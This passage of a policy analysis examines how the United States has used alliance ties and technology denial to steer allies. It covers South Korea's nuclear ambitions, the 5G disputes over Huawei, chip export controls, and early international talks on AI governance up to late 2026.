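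| Cooperation from other suppliers | Hardly relevant, since its own industry was strong | Canada withheld its reactor deal; France did not obstruct | West Germany stopped a plant sale; Canada had already sold a reactor | Hardly relevant, since it developed its own weapons |
| Main lever used | Reassurance, with warnings about the alliance | Technology denial | Technology denial, backed by inspections and an informant | Persuasion |
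| Outcome | Signed the NPT in 1969 and ratified it in 1975; kept its fuel-cycle options | Gave up the French plant and suspended the weapons programme in 1976 | Shut down its work in 1977 and dismantled it in 1988 | Tested a bomb in 1960 and kept an independent force |
| Relapse | None known | Missile and explosives work continued; undeclared experiments until 2000 | Secret work found in 1978 and again in the 1980s | Never stopped |

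## Allies that doubt the guarantee again, 1991 to 2026

In late 1991 the United States began removing its nuclear weapons from South Korea, as part of a worldwide withdrawal of short-range warheads. The US nuclear umbrella over South Korea then depended on submarines, bombers and missiles based elsewhere. Early in 1992 North and South Korea promised each other that they would have no nuclear weapons and no enrichment or reprocessing plants. North Korea broke the promise and tested a nuclear device in October 2006.

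In Pacific Forum's *The US and Its Indo-Pacific Allies* (2025), Alexander Hynd and Max Broad count six North Korean nuclear tests since 2006 and put the country's arsenal at about 50 warheads in January 2024. They think North Korea can probably deliver a warhead to the American mainland, though nobody has confirmed it. South Koreans therefore ask whether an American president would risk San Francisco to defend Seoul, as de Gaulle once asked about Paris. They also fear a deal in which North Korea gives up only its long-range missiles, which would make Americans safer but leave Seoul within range.

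### A remark and a declaration

On 11 January 2023 President Yoon Suk Yeol said that if the North Korean threat grew worse, South Korea might "introduce tactical nuclear weapons or build them on our own". Herzog and Sukin (2023) call the remark off-the-cuff in *The Dueling Nuclear Nightmares Behind the South Korean President’s Alarming Comments*, but it brought into the open a view once confined to hawkish commentators, defence intellectuals and former military officials.

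Yoon may have been bargaining. Hynd and Broad point to an American indictment of an alleged unregistered agent for South Korea, which quotes a conversation recorded the day before Yoon spoke. In it a South Korean official allegedly said Seoul wanted "a nuclear consultation group with the US" and a part in nuclear decisions. Three months later Seoul got such a group. Yoon's national security adviser said the Americans had proposed a separate document, but Seoul could still have asked for the group. Lanoszka doubts that an ally can safely use a weapons programme as a bargaining chip, but Yoon had no programme and so risked much less than Park had. West German ministers had similarly used American fears to argue for a NATO nuclear fleet.

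Yoon and President Joe Biden announced their agreement, the White House's *Washington Declaration* (2023), on 26 April. Biden promised to "make every effort to consult" South Korea before using nuclear weapons on the peninsula, and to answer any North Korean nuclear attack with a swift and overwhelming response. He also promised more visible deployments, beginning with a visit by a submarine armed with nuclear missiles. Yoon declared full confidence in American protection and reaffirmed his country's obligations under the NPT and its civil nuclear agreement with the United States. A new Nuclear Consultative Group would discuss nuclear planning and work out how South Korean conventional forces could support American nuclear operations.

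The group gave Seoul no say over the use of nuclear weapons, which Biden stressed he alone could order. When a South Korean official said that South Koreans would feel they were sharing American weapons, Edgard Kagan of the US National Security Council publicly contradicted him. Kagan also said that the group would differ fundamentally from NATO's Nuclear Planning Group (The Korea Times, *Washington Declaration will help deter NK threat but not 'nuclear sharing' agreement*, 2023).

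South Korean critics noticed what Yoon had conceded, and the conservative *Chosun Ilbo* complained of tighter "nuclear shackles". Daum's *What the Washington Declaration means*, a column that Hynd and Broad attribute to the former diplomat Wi Sung-lac, describes the agreement as an American move to pre-empt a South Korean bomb. Wi later became national security adviser to Yoon's successor, Lee Jae-myung.

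Most of the consultation has survived changes of government in both countries. The group first met in Seoul on 18 July 2023, according to the White House's *Joint Readout of the Inaugural U.S.-ROK Nuclear Consultative Group Meeting* (2023). Its seventh meeting was due in Washington on 7 and 8 December 2026, according to The Korea Times' *S. Korea, US to hold strategic talks on NK nuclear deterrence next* (2026). From 29 September to 2 October 2026, the two militaries held Iron Mace, a tabletop exercise in combining American nuclear and South Korean conventional forces. But in August they had scaled down a much larger joint exercise on President Trump's order, according to The Korea Times' *S. Korea, US stage tabletop drills on integrating conventional, nuclear capabilities* (2026).

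Hynd and Broad judge that the two governments have largely kept their 2023 promises, but that this has had a limited effect on South Korean confidence and has not restrained the country's nuclear ambitions enough.

### Trusting the umbrella and wanting a bomb

*Preventive Nuclearization* (Kim and Jeong, 2025), which draws on surveys by the East Asia Institute (EAI) and the Korea Institute for National Unification (KINU), cites evidence that South Koreans with more trust in the US guarantee are, if anything, more likely to support a bomb. This suggests that fear of abandonment is not the main reason South Koreans want one, because if it were, those who trust the United States should want one least.

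| Survey | Subject | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gallup Korea, 2017 | A South Korean bomb | 60% in favour |
| Chicago Council on Global Affairs, published February 2022 | A South Korean bomb; the return of American tactical weapons | 71% and 56% in favour |
| The same survey | Confidence in American extended deterrence in a conflict | 61% confident |
| EAI, 2023 | The likely American response to a North Korean nuclear attack | 34.4% nuclear, 55.8% military but not nuclear, about 10% none |
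| EAI, 2023 | Whether the Washington Declaration was an adequate response to the nuclear threat | 57.7% thought so |
| KINU, 2023 | Trust in the American nuclear umbrella | 72.1% trusted it |

The political scientist Lauren Sukin tested the connection with experiments, which, unlike polls, can show causation. Sukin (2020) proposed in *Credible Nuclear Security Commitments Can Backfire* that a very believable guarantee may frighten the people it protects, because their ally might use nuclear weapons unnecessarily. She surveyed South Koreans in 2018 and 2019 and gave some of them information about how likely the United States was to use its weapons on their behalf.

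In the 2019 survey, support for a South Korean bomb was 71 per cent among respondents who read that the United States would be very likely to answer a North Korean nuclear attack with nuclear weapons, and 58 per cent among those given no such information. The increase was larger among people who opposed any use of nuclear weapons. Summarising her research in *Yongusil 103*, Sukin (2021) reports that a majority believed the United States would draw their country into an avoidable conflict, and one respondent wanted a bomb "to contain the United States".

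Here the ally, not the patron, fears entrapment. The earlier model leaves this out because it assumes that a more believable guarantee can only make a bomb less attractive. But Sukin's respondents read about nuclear retaliation, not about troops or conventional defence. Her result is a reason for caution about nuclear reassurance, some of which the United States promised in 2023 when it agreed to show its nuclear forces around Korea more often. She notes that flights by American bombers in 2013 had fed fears of escalation. The promise to consult Seoul before using nuclear weapons fits her findings better because it addresses the worry that Washington will act alone.

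Kim and Jeong think instead that South Koreans trust the guarantee today but expect it to weaken, and would rather have a bomb before that happens. In the KINU survey, 61.4 per cent thought China was likely to overtake the United States as the leading power, and most of those expected it within thirty years. When the question took nuclear weapons into account, more respondents thought North Korea was stronger than thought South Korea was. In the EAI data, Kim and Jeong found that people who worried about these shifts were more likely to support a bomb.

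Sukin's evidence is stronger on cause, because she assigned respondents the information they saw, while Kim and Jeong rely on correlations in one poll. Someone who already wants a bomb may be more willing to say that the United States is in decline. But their account, unlike hers, explains why a country might want its own weapons even if it thought its ally perfectly prudent. Both accounts could be right about different people, and Sukin found a minority who wanted a bomb out of the traditional fear of abandonment.

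Some of this support weakens when people learn about sanctions. Sukin stresses that 72 per cent of the bomb's supporters in 2019 kept their view after reading that sanctions would certainly follow, but more than a quarter did not. Losing that share of the 58 per cent baseline would leave about 42 per cent in favour, short of a majority. Hynd and Broad cite an experiment by Sangyong Son and Jong Hee Park (2023) as evidence that information about economic sanctions could reduce support considerably. A government deciding whether to build the bomb would often hear about such costs, from its exporters as well as from Washington.

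### Enrichment, reprocessing and submarines

In 1975 American officials would not accept a small reprocessing plant in South Korea, even with international inspectors inside it. Fifty years later, after Trump and Lee met in Gyeongju on 29 October 2025, their governments issued the White House's *Joint Fact Sheet on President Donald J. Trump’s Meeting* (2025). In it the United States supported "the process that will lead to" civil enrichment and reprocessing in South Korea, subject to American law and the existing nuclear agreement. It also approved South Korea's plan to build nuclear-powered attack submarines and offered to help find fuel for them.

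Seoul's promises in the same document included investing $350 billion in American industry, buying $25 billion of American arms by 2030 and raising its defence spending. Seoul also got lower tariffs in return. Washington did not ask for a new pledge against nuclear weapons.

Davenport (2025), in *U.S. Supports South Korean Enrichment, Reprocessing*, describes this support as a break with a policy that both American parties had long backed. South Korea had asked for years for the right to enrich uranium and reprocess spent fuel, and the United States had refused. When the two countries renewed their nuclear agreement in 2015, the United States kept its veto but set up a joint commission that could one day approve enrichment up to 20 per cent uranium-235. The cap is less restrictive than it sounds, because enriching natural uranium to 20 per cent takes most of the work needed to reach weapons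 grade.

The old policy had kept South Korea further from a bomb than the NPT alone would have, but it had also kept the country dependent on foreign reactor fuel. Davenport notes that the United States could demand the return of material and equipment that an ally had misused, but that the demand would be hard to enforce and might come too late.

South Korea has civilian reasons for wanting the change. Its reactors have produced a lot of spent fuel, and it wants to offer fuel with the reactors it exports. The change would also remove the grievance of 1975, that Washington denied South Korea what it allowed Japan. Lee is not calling for a bomb. But a year before the fact sheet, at the end of Biden's term, the US Energy Department had listed South Korea as a "sensitive country", a label for states that pose a proliferation risk.

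The submarines raise a separate difficulty because the 2015 agreement forbids military use of the material it covers. Seoul is therefore seeking an arrangement under Section 91 of the US Atomic Energy Act, which deals with military cooperation, and its officials cite Australia's submarine agreement with the United States and Britain as a precedent. Under Article 14 of the standard safeguards agreement, a state may withdraw nuclear material from ordinary inspection for a non-explosive military use, such as a submarine reactor. South Korea told the International Atomic Energy Agency in September 2026 that it wanted to begin consultations on this, according to The Korea Times' *Time to turn ROK-US agreement into action* (2026). It plans to use uranium enriched to below 20 per cent, which would be less useful for weapons than the fuel in American submarines.

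In early November 2026 South Korea's arms procurement agency approved the acquisition strategy for its nuclear-powered submarines, but the government still had no agreement with the United States on fuel. Work is due to start in 2027, and the first submarine is due to enter service in the late 2030s. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Korea fast-tracks nuclear submarine project* reports that a minister had earlier estimated the cost at 28.9 trillion won, or about $21 billion. The two countries opened talks on fuel in Seoul in June, but a second round planned for July had not taken place by early November. The Democrats won both houses of Congress that month, and a former South Korean vice defence minister told The Korea Times, in *Korea's nuclear submarine project faces hurdles despite key approval* (2026), that the party's many advocates of non-proliferation might add constraints.

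The talks on enrichment and reprocessing had also made little progress. Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. sees scope for nuclear fuel-cycle cooperation with Korea* reports that an American official saw opportunities for cooperation but said "there are a lot of issues" to work through. The United States has reversed its policy, but South Korea still needs American consent for both activities.

South Korean officials connect the veto with investment in the United States. In The Korea Times' *Korea expects faster progress in security talks with US following investment announcement* (2026), the foreign ministry said it hoped the $200 billion of investment projects Trump had just announced would speed up the security talks. A vice minister had told parliament that the two subjects were "closely linked". Seoul now seems to expect that such investment can bring it closer to having a reprocessing plant.

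### Second guarantors in Europe

European allies have looked for protection from other nuclear powers as well as from Washington. In February 2025, days before the election that made him chancellor, Friedrich Merz said Germany should discuss with Britain and France whether their nuclear weapons could protect it too. In March the Polish prime minister, Donald Tusk, told parliament that Poland was talking to France about the French nuclear umbrella and should look into opportunities connected with nuclear weapons. Poland's then president, Andrzej Duda, wanted American warheads on Polish soil instead.

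On 10 July 2025 Britain and France agreed in the Northwood Declaration that they could coordinate their nuclear forces while keeping them independent, and that both would respond to any extreme threat to Europe. In March 2026 President Emmanuel Macron offered allies, including Germany and Poland, a part in French nuclear exercises and the possibility of temporarily hosting French nuclear-capable aircraft. The French president would still decide alone whether to use the weapons. France has a few hundred warheads while the United States has several thousand, and Britain buys its missiles from the United States, so neither could simply take America's place.

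A second guarantor weakens the first one's threat to leave, because the ally would no longer be alone, but it also gives the ally less reason to build a bomb. In the earlier model, suppose the ally whose belief in its patron is 0.6 also sees a separate 0.3 chance that a second guarantor would defend it if the first did not. Its net gain from building falls from 10 to 4, and the damage it would suffer if the first patron left falls from 30 to 21. A threat to leave now stops the programme if the ally sees about a one in five chance that the first patron means it, compared with one in three before.

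In this example, the first patron has less power over its ally but also needs less to prevent a bomb. For demands unrelated to nuclear weapons, it has less power but needs as much as before. An ally without a bomb would lose 60 if its only patron left, but 42 if it still had a second one, and the second guarantor does not make a demand about trade or military spending easier to accept. The example also assumes that the second guarantor would stay if the ally started a nuclear programme. If France threatened to leave as well, the ally would have even more to lose.

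### Threatening to leave an ally that expects it

South Korea has no European-style alternative, and some scholars expect American protection to become less reliable whoever is president. Lind and Press (2025) see a growing possibility that, even after Trump, American voters will choose leaders who give allies less support. Kelly (2025), in *Original version of my Foreign Affairs essay on South Korean nuclearization*, thinks any Republican successor will probably share Trump's disdain for allies. He adds that Russian nuclear threats have limited American help for Ukraine, and that North Korea could try making similar threats in a war with the South.

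An ally has no reason to give up a bomb to keep its patron's protection if it expects the patron to leave anyway. Carter's threat to Park had this weakness in 1977, because he had already ordered US ground troops home. Trump has added to the problem by treating the troops as a bargaining chip. In his first term he demanded that South Korea pay about five times as much towards the cost of keeping them there, and Kim and Jeong cite reports that he considered using a withdrawal as leverage in trade and defence talks. A South Korean president who gave up a weapons programme to keep the troops could still lose them in the next dispute over money.

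In 2023, most South Koreans did not expect the United States to abandon them soon. If Kim and Jeong are right, South Koreans trust the guarantee for now but doubt it in the long run. In that case, an American threat to leave could probably still stop a weapons programme discovered early, though it would confirm the doubt that led Seoul to start one. To remove that doubt, Washington would have to combine the threat with the assurance of lasting protection that Gerzhoy recommends, but no president can promise what the next one will do.

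The United States would also have to want to use its guarantee as leverage. Lind and Press argued in the *Washington Post* in 2021 that South Korea might be better off with its own bomb. Their critics replied in *War on the Rocks* that a South Korean bomb would damage both the alliance and South Korea's security. An administration that agreed with Lind and Press would have no reason to threaten to withdraw the guarantee over a South Korean weapons programme.

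Technology denial depends less on trust. *Long road ahead for Korea-US nuclear sub cooperation, says ex-US official* (Lee, 2026) reports that in June 2026 Eliot Kang, a former American assistant secretary of state for non-proliferation, warned Seoul that talk of nuclear arms could complicate the submarine negotiations. Ambassador Sneider gave Prime Minister Kim Jong-pil a similar warning about a reactor loan in 1975. The warning probably has less force now. South Korea builds and exports reactors, and the American official who saw scope for cooperation in 2026 also said that the United States needed experienced Korean companies for its own nuclear expansion. Washington still controls the submarine fuel and the consent to enrichment that Seoul wants. If it grants that consent and South Korea builds an enrichment plant, a later threat to cut off reactor fuel will frighten Seoul much less than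 it frightened Park.

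## US pressure on allies over telecoms, chips and AI, 2018 to 2026

Since 2018 the United States has pressed allies to keep Chinese equipment out of their mobile networks, to stop selling China the machines that make advanced chips, and to keep American AI chips out of Chinese hands. These disputes are the closest modern evidence on whether an ally will change its technology policy because its protector wants it to. They match the nuclear cases only in part, because Washington wanted allies to turn away Chinese suppliers and customers, and no measure it enforced capped an ally's own AI development.

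### The letter to Berlin

By 2019 the Chinese company Huawei was the world's largest maker of telecoms equipment, and many European operators planned to use it for 5G, the next generation of mobile networks. American officials argued that China could use the equipment to spy, and that inspecting it in advance would not help much because 5G runs largely on software and the manufacturer could change how a network behaved with a single update. Australia had already banned Huawei's technology, and New Zealand had restricted it.

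On 7 March 2019 Germany announced that it would not bar any company from bidding for 5G contracts. The next day the American ambassador, Richard Grenell, warned the economy minister, Peter Altmaier, in a letter that the United States could not maintain "the same level of cooperation" with German security agencies if Chinese suppliers took part (DW, *US warns Germany over Huawei contracts*, 2019). An American official described the letter to CNN as a threat to curtail Germany's access to US intelligence (*US warns Germany that using Huawei tech will come at a cost*, 2019). Secretary of State Mike Pompeo had told European allies in February that Huawei equipment near important American systems would make it harder for the United States to "partner alongside them".

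This was a mild form of alliance coercion. Intelligence is part of the protection an ally receives, but neither report of the letter mentions American troops or NATO's promise to defend Germany. Grenell could also present the penalty as a precaution, since secrets shared over a distrusted network may leak. That made the warning easier to believe, but it also gave Germany an easy way to respond, which was to keep Huawei out of the most sensitive parts of the network and still buy its antennas.

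In public, the Germans were unmoved. Michael Grosse-Brömer, a politician from Chancellor Angela Merkel's party, said they did not need "tips from US ambassadors", DW reported. Washington's position was awkward because small rural US carriers were using Huawei equipment with federal subsidies, in some cases near military bases.

The operators were more cautious than the government. Deutsche Telekom's *5G plus China equals question marks* explains that the company decided in 2019, "in view of the security discussion", to remove Huawei from its core network, where most of the data processing takes place. The American warnings were part of that discussion and may have contributed to the decision. But the company kept Huawei as one of its two main suppliers of antenna equipment. Changing its 4G suppliers for 5G would have meant replacing much of what it had already built.

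### Britain's two decisions

Britain had heard the same American arguments, and in January 2020 it also chose a compromise. It excluded Huawei from the core of its 5G networks and limited the company to 35 per cent of the access network, which connects phones to masts. On 14 July 2020, it banned operators from buying Huawei's 5G equipment after the end of that year and told them to remove all of it by the end of 2027.

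The UK government's *Huawei to be removed from UK 5G networks by 2027* attributes the removal to new American sanctions. Britain had not removed Huawei after May 2019, when the United States put the company on its Entity List, a blacklist that restricts sales of American technology. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre took that listing into account before January 2020 and judged the risk manageable. In most cases the restrictions applied only to products with more than 25 per cent American content, and many of Huawei's components had less. Huawei had also stockpiled the parts it expected to lose, and its own chip designers were replacing others.

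On 15 May 2020 the United States closed off that option with a rule requiring factories that used American tools or software to get an American licence before making chips to Huawei's designs. Chip factories almost everywhere depend on such tools or software. The NCSC saw two lawful ways for Huawei to go on supplying Britain. Huawei could redesign its products around other companies' chips, which the agency did not trust it to do safely, or recreate the chip industry without American technology, which would normally take decades.

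The rule also threatened Britain's system for managing the risk from Huawei's equipment. Since 2010 that system, agreed with the company, had relied on a centre in Banbury where staff examined Huawei's products for weaknesses. Because Huawei owned the centre, the sanctions appeared to stop it from sending its own products there. That put in doubt the inspections Britain had cited to justify its January compromise.

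The 2020 US rule withheld chips from Huawei, which made Huawei's equipment a worse purchase. The United States had not threatened to withhold anything from Britain. In the earlier model, the rule raised c, the cost of the ally's project, whereas the Korean reactor loan worked through e, the penalty for going ahead. The distinction matters because a penalty depends on the patron being willing to punish a friend, and the 2020 rule worked without punishing Britain.

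Other things had changed between January and July. Adam Segal, of the Council on Foreign Relations, lists American pressure, the pandemic and China's crackdown in Hong Kong. *The U.K. is finally banning Huawei's 5G equipment* (Meyer, 2020) points to the many Conservative members of Parliament who wanted a ban. The government could have wanted a ban for these reasons and used the NCSC's technical findings to justify it. But according to the same government statement, its experts had made clear in January that further sanctions might change their assessment, which makes it less likely that they invented the reason in July.

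The sanctions explain the ban on new purchases better than they explain the removal of old equipment, which probably owed more to politics. The NCSC found that the May rule did not affect support and maintenance for equipment already in the network, although it worried that the next American rule might.

### Germany takes another four years

The same sanctions applied to the equipment that Huawei sold to Germany, but Germany did not follow Britain. The German government did not sign contracts with its three large operators until July 2024. According to the German Federal Ministry of the Interior's *Greater security and technological sovereignty for the German 5G mobile network* (2024), the operators agreed to remove critical components made by Huawei and ZTE, another Chinese manufacturer, from their core networks by the end of 2026. They have until the end of 2029 to replace the two companies'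 management software in the rest of the network.

These terms were lenient. The antennas and their base stations, which make up most of a mobile network, could largely stay, and Deutsche Telekom had decided five years earlier to remove Chinese equipment from its core network. The government had also extended the first deadline by a year. Bloomberg (2024) had reported that the Digital Ministry, led by the business-friendly Free Democrats, opposed a stricter plan.

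The ministry's statement justifies the contracts by Germany's own concerns, chiefly sabotage, espionage and dependence on a single source. It does not mention American pressure, though a government would be unlikely to publicise it. The ministry's review considered, among other things, whether the components were in line with the security policy goals of Germany, the European Union and NATO, so the alliance played some part in the decision.

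In June 2026 a member of parliament said that almost 60 per cent of Deutsche Telekom's base stations used Chinese technology, according to DW's *德國總理梅爾茨：德國電信網絡中安全戰略為優先考量* (2026). Chancellor Friedrich Merz replied that China largely kept European companies out of its networks, and that Germany had no reason to admit Chinese companies where there was also a security risk. In November the Federal Network Agency was planning to classify every function of a 5G base station as critical, which could lead to a far wider ban on Chinese equipment. The operators called this disproportionate, and replacing the equipment could cost billions, dts Nachrichtenagentur reported in *5G* (2026). Yeni Şafak's *Germany to ban Chinese telecom gear from 5G networks* names Nokia, Ericsson and Samsung as alternative suppliers.

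If the ban goes through, Germany will be roughly where Grenell wanted it, more than seven years after his letter. The letter probably had little to do with the change, which the officials involved attribute to a "turning point in security policy" and to unfair trade.

### Foreign goods under American law

The rule that led Britain to change its position is a foreign direct product rule. Export controls normally apply to goods that leave the country imposing them. Foreign direct product rules extend American controls to goods that have never been in the United States, if they are the direct product of certain American technology or software, or if they come from a factory whose main equipment is a direct product of such technology or software (Faegre Drinker, 2024).

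If a factory in Taiwan makes a chip that a Chinese company designed, it may need Washington's permission to deliver the chip if the factory's machines were themselves built with controlled American technology. This applies even if the chip's American content is below the 25 per cent threshold, because the test is how the chip was made. A supplier that ignores the rule risks further sanctions. The NCSC noted that Washington had already used a "denial order" against ZTE, and that one against Huawei could have stopped it from supporting even equipment it had already sold.

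The rule applies directly to an ally's companies, so unlike a diplomatic request, it does not require the allied government's agreement.

The Netherlands and Japan make many of the machines used to produce advanced chips. In early 2023 they reached an understanding with Washington about sales to China, and both introduced their own controls later that year. *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), issued in December by the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, extended US export controls to more foreign-made goods. Torres Trade Law's *New Rules Further Restrict China's Access to Semiconductor Technology* explains that one of the bureau's two new rules covers foreign chip-making tools bound for China and other countries under a US arms embargo.

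The bureau exempted 33 countries from some of the new licence requirements for these tools. CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 4 to Part 742* (2024) reproduces the list, which includes Japan and the Netherlands. An exempt government keeps more control over its own companies' sales, which matters a good deal to a country with a large tool industry.

South Korea and Taiwan are not exempt, although both depend on the United States for their security and are central to the chip industry. Austria, Ireland and Switzerland are exempt, although they are neutral and have no US security guarantee. The bureau was therefore not rewarding alliance membership. Cooperation on export controls better explains the exemptions for the Netherlands and Japan, but it can't easily explain those for Bulgaria and Iceland, which are not major producers of chip-making machinery.

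The exemption may have rewarded the Dutch and Japanese for adopting their controls, but it cannot have prompted them to, because they adopted the controls in 2023 and the exemption list came out in December 2024. Both governments had seen in 2020 how far Washington would extend its law, though, and could have expected it to do the same to their own companies if they refused to act. If they acted on that expectation, technology denial worked before the US had to impose it, much as Miller argues nuclear sanctions do. They may also simply have shared the American worry about China. Their adoption of controls is consistent with both explanations, so it can't show which is right.

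In November 2026 the Senate was considering proposals to compel allies such as the Netherlands and Japan to match American restrictions on sales to Chinese chipmakers, according to WOKV's *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*. The two countries had evidently kept some freedom to set controls that differed from American ones.

### A ranking of friends

On 13 January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration published the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, known as the diffusion rule. It required a licence to export advanced AI chips to any country, with exceptions that depended on which of three groups the country was in.

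Mondaq's *Commerce Imposes Sweeping New Rule Restricting Exports Of AI Chips* lists the 18 partners in the top group, which could import the chips largely without restriction. They included Britain, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. Countries under an American arms embargo, such as China and Russia, could not import the chips. Every other country faced a limit on how many it could import under the main licensing scheme. Small orders, such as those from universities, did not need a licence (Semafor, *US announces new controls on artificial intelligence*, 2025).

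The rule also covered model weights, the numbers that a system learns in training and that largely determine its output. Exporting the weights of an unpublished model required a licence if its developer had used more than 10²⁶ operations to train it. This threshold applied to exports, so an ally with enough chips could train a model of any size.

The middle group, which included NATO members such as Poland, Portugal and Greece, would have had difficulty obtaining chips because of national limits on supply. Of all the measures since 2018, these limits came closest to restricting how much AI an ally could develop. They would have worked entirely through supply, without the United States asking Poland to promise anything.

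Washington never enforced the AI Diffusion Rule. In May 2025, before exporters had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and told enforcement officials to ignore it in the meantime. One reason it gave was diplomatic tension with partners that the rule had relegated to "second-tier" status, according to Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Reverses Course On AI Diffusion Rule* (2025). It also said the rule burdened industry and stifled American innovation. Nvidia, the main American designer of AI chips, had attacked the rule from the first day.

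Nvidia's opposition shows a weakness of technology denial. American companies lose sales when Washington withholds their products, so they have reason to lobby against it. This weakness was less visible in 1975, when Congress was eager to hold back South Korea's reactor loan.

The new administration planned to negotiate chip supplies with each country separately. Hours after it announced the change, during President Trump's visit to the Middle East, Nvidia and AMD announced large deals with Saudi Arabia, according to Capacity Media's *US eases AI chip exports for allies, cracks down on Huawei hardware*. Unlike a published ranking, which treats every country in a group alike, separate deals let Washington ask each buyer for something different, including things unrelated to AI.

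### Pax Silica

In December 2025 the State Department launched Pax Silica, a group of countries that cooperate on the AI supply chain, from minerals and energy to finished chips. Australia, Israel, Japan, Singapore and South Korea were among the founders, and Qatar and the United Arab Emirates joined in January 2026. Germany, the Netherlands and Greece had joined by the June 2026 summit. Jewish Insider's *State Department champions economic initiative uniting allies toward AI, tech collaboration* (2026) puts the total after that summit at 22, while IANS's *PaxSilica AI Alliance Grows to 24 Nations* (2026) puts it at 24. The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) reports that the Commission signed for the EU as a whole.

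Pax Silica offers its members a place in an industry, not a defence pact. Jacob Helberg, the American official who designed it, told Jewish Insider that it had brought Israel and Qatar to agree that "shared supply chains are more important than shared ideologies".

The grouping also pushes AI policy away from limits. At the June summit, 35 countries endorsed a separate declaration committing them to pro-growth policies over strict regulation of AI, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026). Helberg told reporters that "there's no ceiling to technology". If American influence affected allies' own AI development in 2026, it encouraged more of it.

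On 15 November 2026 the United States and nine other members signed a further declaration in San Francisco, reproduced in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026). They called the protection of sensitive technologies "a shared endeavor" and proposed five working groups. Singapore and the United Arab Emirates were among the signatories, and within about a day the Commerce Department issued a rule requiring licences to export advanced AI chips to either country.

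The new rule formally ended the diffusion rule, including its control on model weights. Under the replacement controls described in Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, with an exception for certain American-related parties. They also need one for the United Arab Emirates unless only pre-approved entities are involved. Under the same controls, chip designers based in Israel, a founder of Pax Silica, cannot get the automatic authorisation open to designers in closer partner countries. They need individual approval before factories can freely ship their most advanced chips.

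| Partner | Diffusion rule, January 2025 | Pax Silica | Chip rule, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | Top group | Founder | No new licence for the country |
| South Korea | Top group | Founder | No new licence for the country |
| Germany | Top group | Joined by June 2026 | No new licence for the country |
| Israel | Middle group | Founder | Chip designers need individual approval |
| Singapore | Middle group | Founder | Licence required, with exceptions |
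| United Arab Emirates | Middle group | Joined January 2026 | Licence required unless all parties have prior approval |

Membership of Pax Silica did little to protect a country from the controls. The licences for Southeast Asia reflect a fear of smuggling. Megaspeed, a Singapore company, was suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China, and both Singapore and Malaysia had looked into chips moving through their territory. Malaysia, which has no American guarantee to lose, said it would not let itself be used to get around export controls.

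The rule also covers rented computing power. A Chinese company that cannot buy an advanced chip may be able to rent one in a foreign data centre and train a model on it remotely. Exporters now need a licence to supply any data centre that provides Chinese companies, or others from embargoed countries, with computing power that scores more than 12 million on the American scale of processing performance. That equals 2,500 chips that each score 4,800, the level at which a chip is controlled regardless of its design. Operators cannot avoid the threshold by splitting the work between linked sites. If an operator does not disclose enough about its customers, the exporter must assume that their use exceeds the threshold.

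WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) calls this a significant change, because the bureau had previously advised that providing computing power was a service outside its rules. Washington now claims a say in how companies in allied countries use chips they already own. So far, it has applied this only to customers from China and other countries under a US arms embargo.

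### Threats and supplies

Technology denial had more effect in these cases than threats to allies' security, but it is hard to judge how much more because Washington barely tried such threats. It warned Germany about intelligence sharing but did not put the country's defence at stake. Germany's refusal in 2019 therefore shows that a small threat failed, but is little evidence of whether a large one would have worked. Few people would have believed an American threat to withdraw troops over mobile network equipment.

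Britain is the only case with good documentary evidence that a particular American action changed a particular allied decision. Even there, the effect depended on British policy, which relied on inspecting Huawei's equipment and so was undone by an American rule that blocked inspection. Germany faced the same rule but had not committed itself to inspection in the same way, and it kept buying the equipment. The United States can cut off supplies to all its allies at once, but each government still decides how much the loss matters.

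The allies also gave up fairly little. Operators that dropped Huawei could buy from Nokia, Ericsson or Samsung, though switching cost money. Dutch and Japanese makers of chipmaking equipment lost some of their Chinese sales but kept the rest of their business. Where the switch was expensive, as with German base stations, allies complied late or not at all.

Each use of this leverage may also weaken it. The NCSC warned in 2020 that companies around the world might build supply chains free of American technology to protect themselves from future sanctions, though it thought Huawei would need decades to do this under normal circumstances. The United States has since ranked friendly countries, dropped the ranking and imposed new licence requirements on some of them, which gives allies a reason to start building such supply chains.

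## Could alliance ties hold a state inside an AI limit?

At the start of December 2026 there was no binding international limit on AI development for alliances to enforce. Governments were negotiating over narrower matters, such as weapons that can kill without human control. In November a UN-backed conference in Geneva agreed to work until 2028 on a possible accord covering these weapons, though even a strong accord would not have restricted the training of AI systems. Associated Press' *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026) reports that seven countries, including NATO member Belgium, had proposed negotiating a rulebook. The conference works by consensus, and activists accused the United States and Russia of blocking stronger language.

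The United States and China agreed in September to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" ("super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred term for AI). Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was to meet by November. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), the two governments planned to share testing methods and open a direct channel to warn each other of serious AI incidents. Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in any military decision that uses AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). No written statement from the talks mentions this agreement, according to VOA's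 *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

None of this limits development, and few people expect the dialogue to do so soon. Experts interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* thought the two countries might set up a system for reporting incidents but would not discuss comprehensive governance. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said September's modest results might already be close to the most the relationship allows.

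The most ambitious plan came from an American ally. On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that AI was approaching a tipping point at which it could improve itself with little or no human involvement. He promised to use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to negotiate a "Manchester Compact". The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four guardrails: human control of AI systems, openness about risks and incidents, independent checks on developers, and public confidence that AI is a force for good. None limits the size of the AI systems a country may train. Burnham hopes to reach agreement at a summit on 27 and 28 November 2027, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards*.

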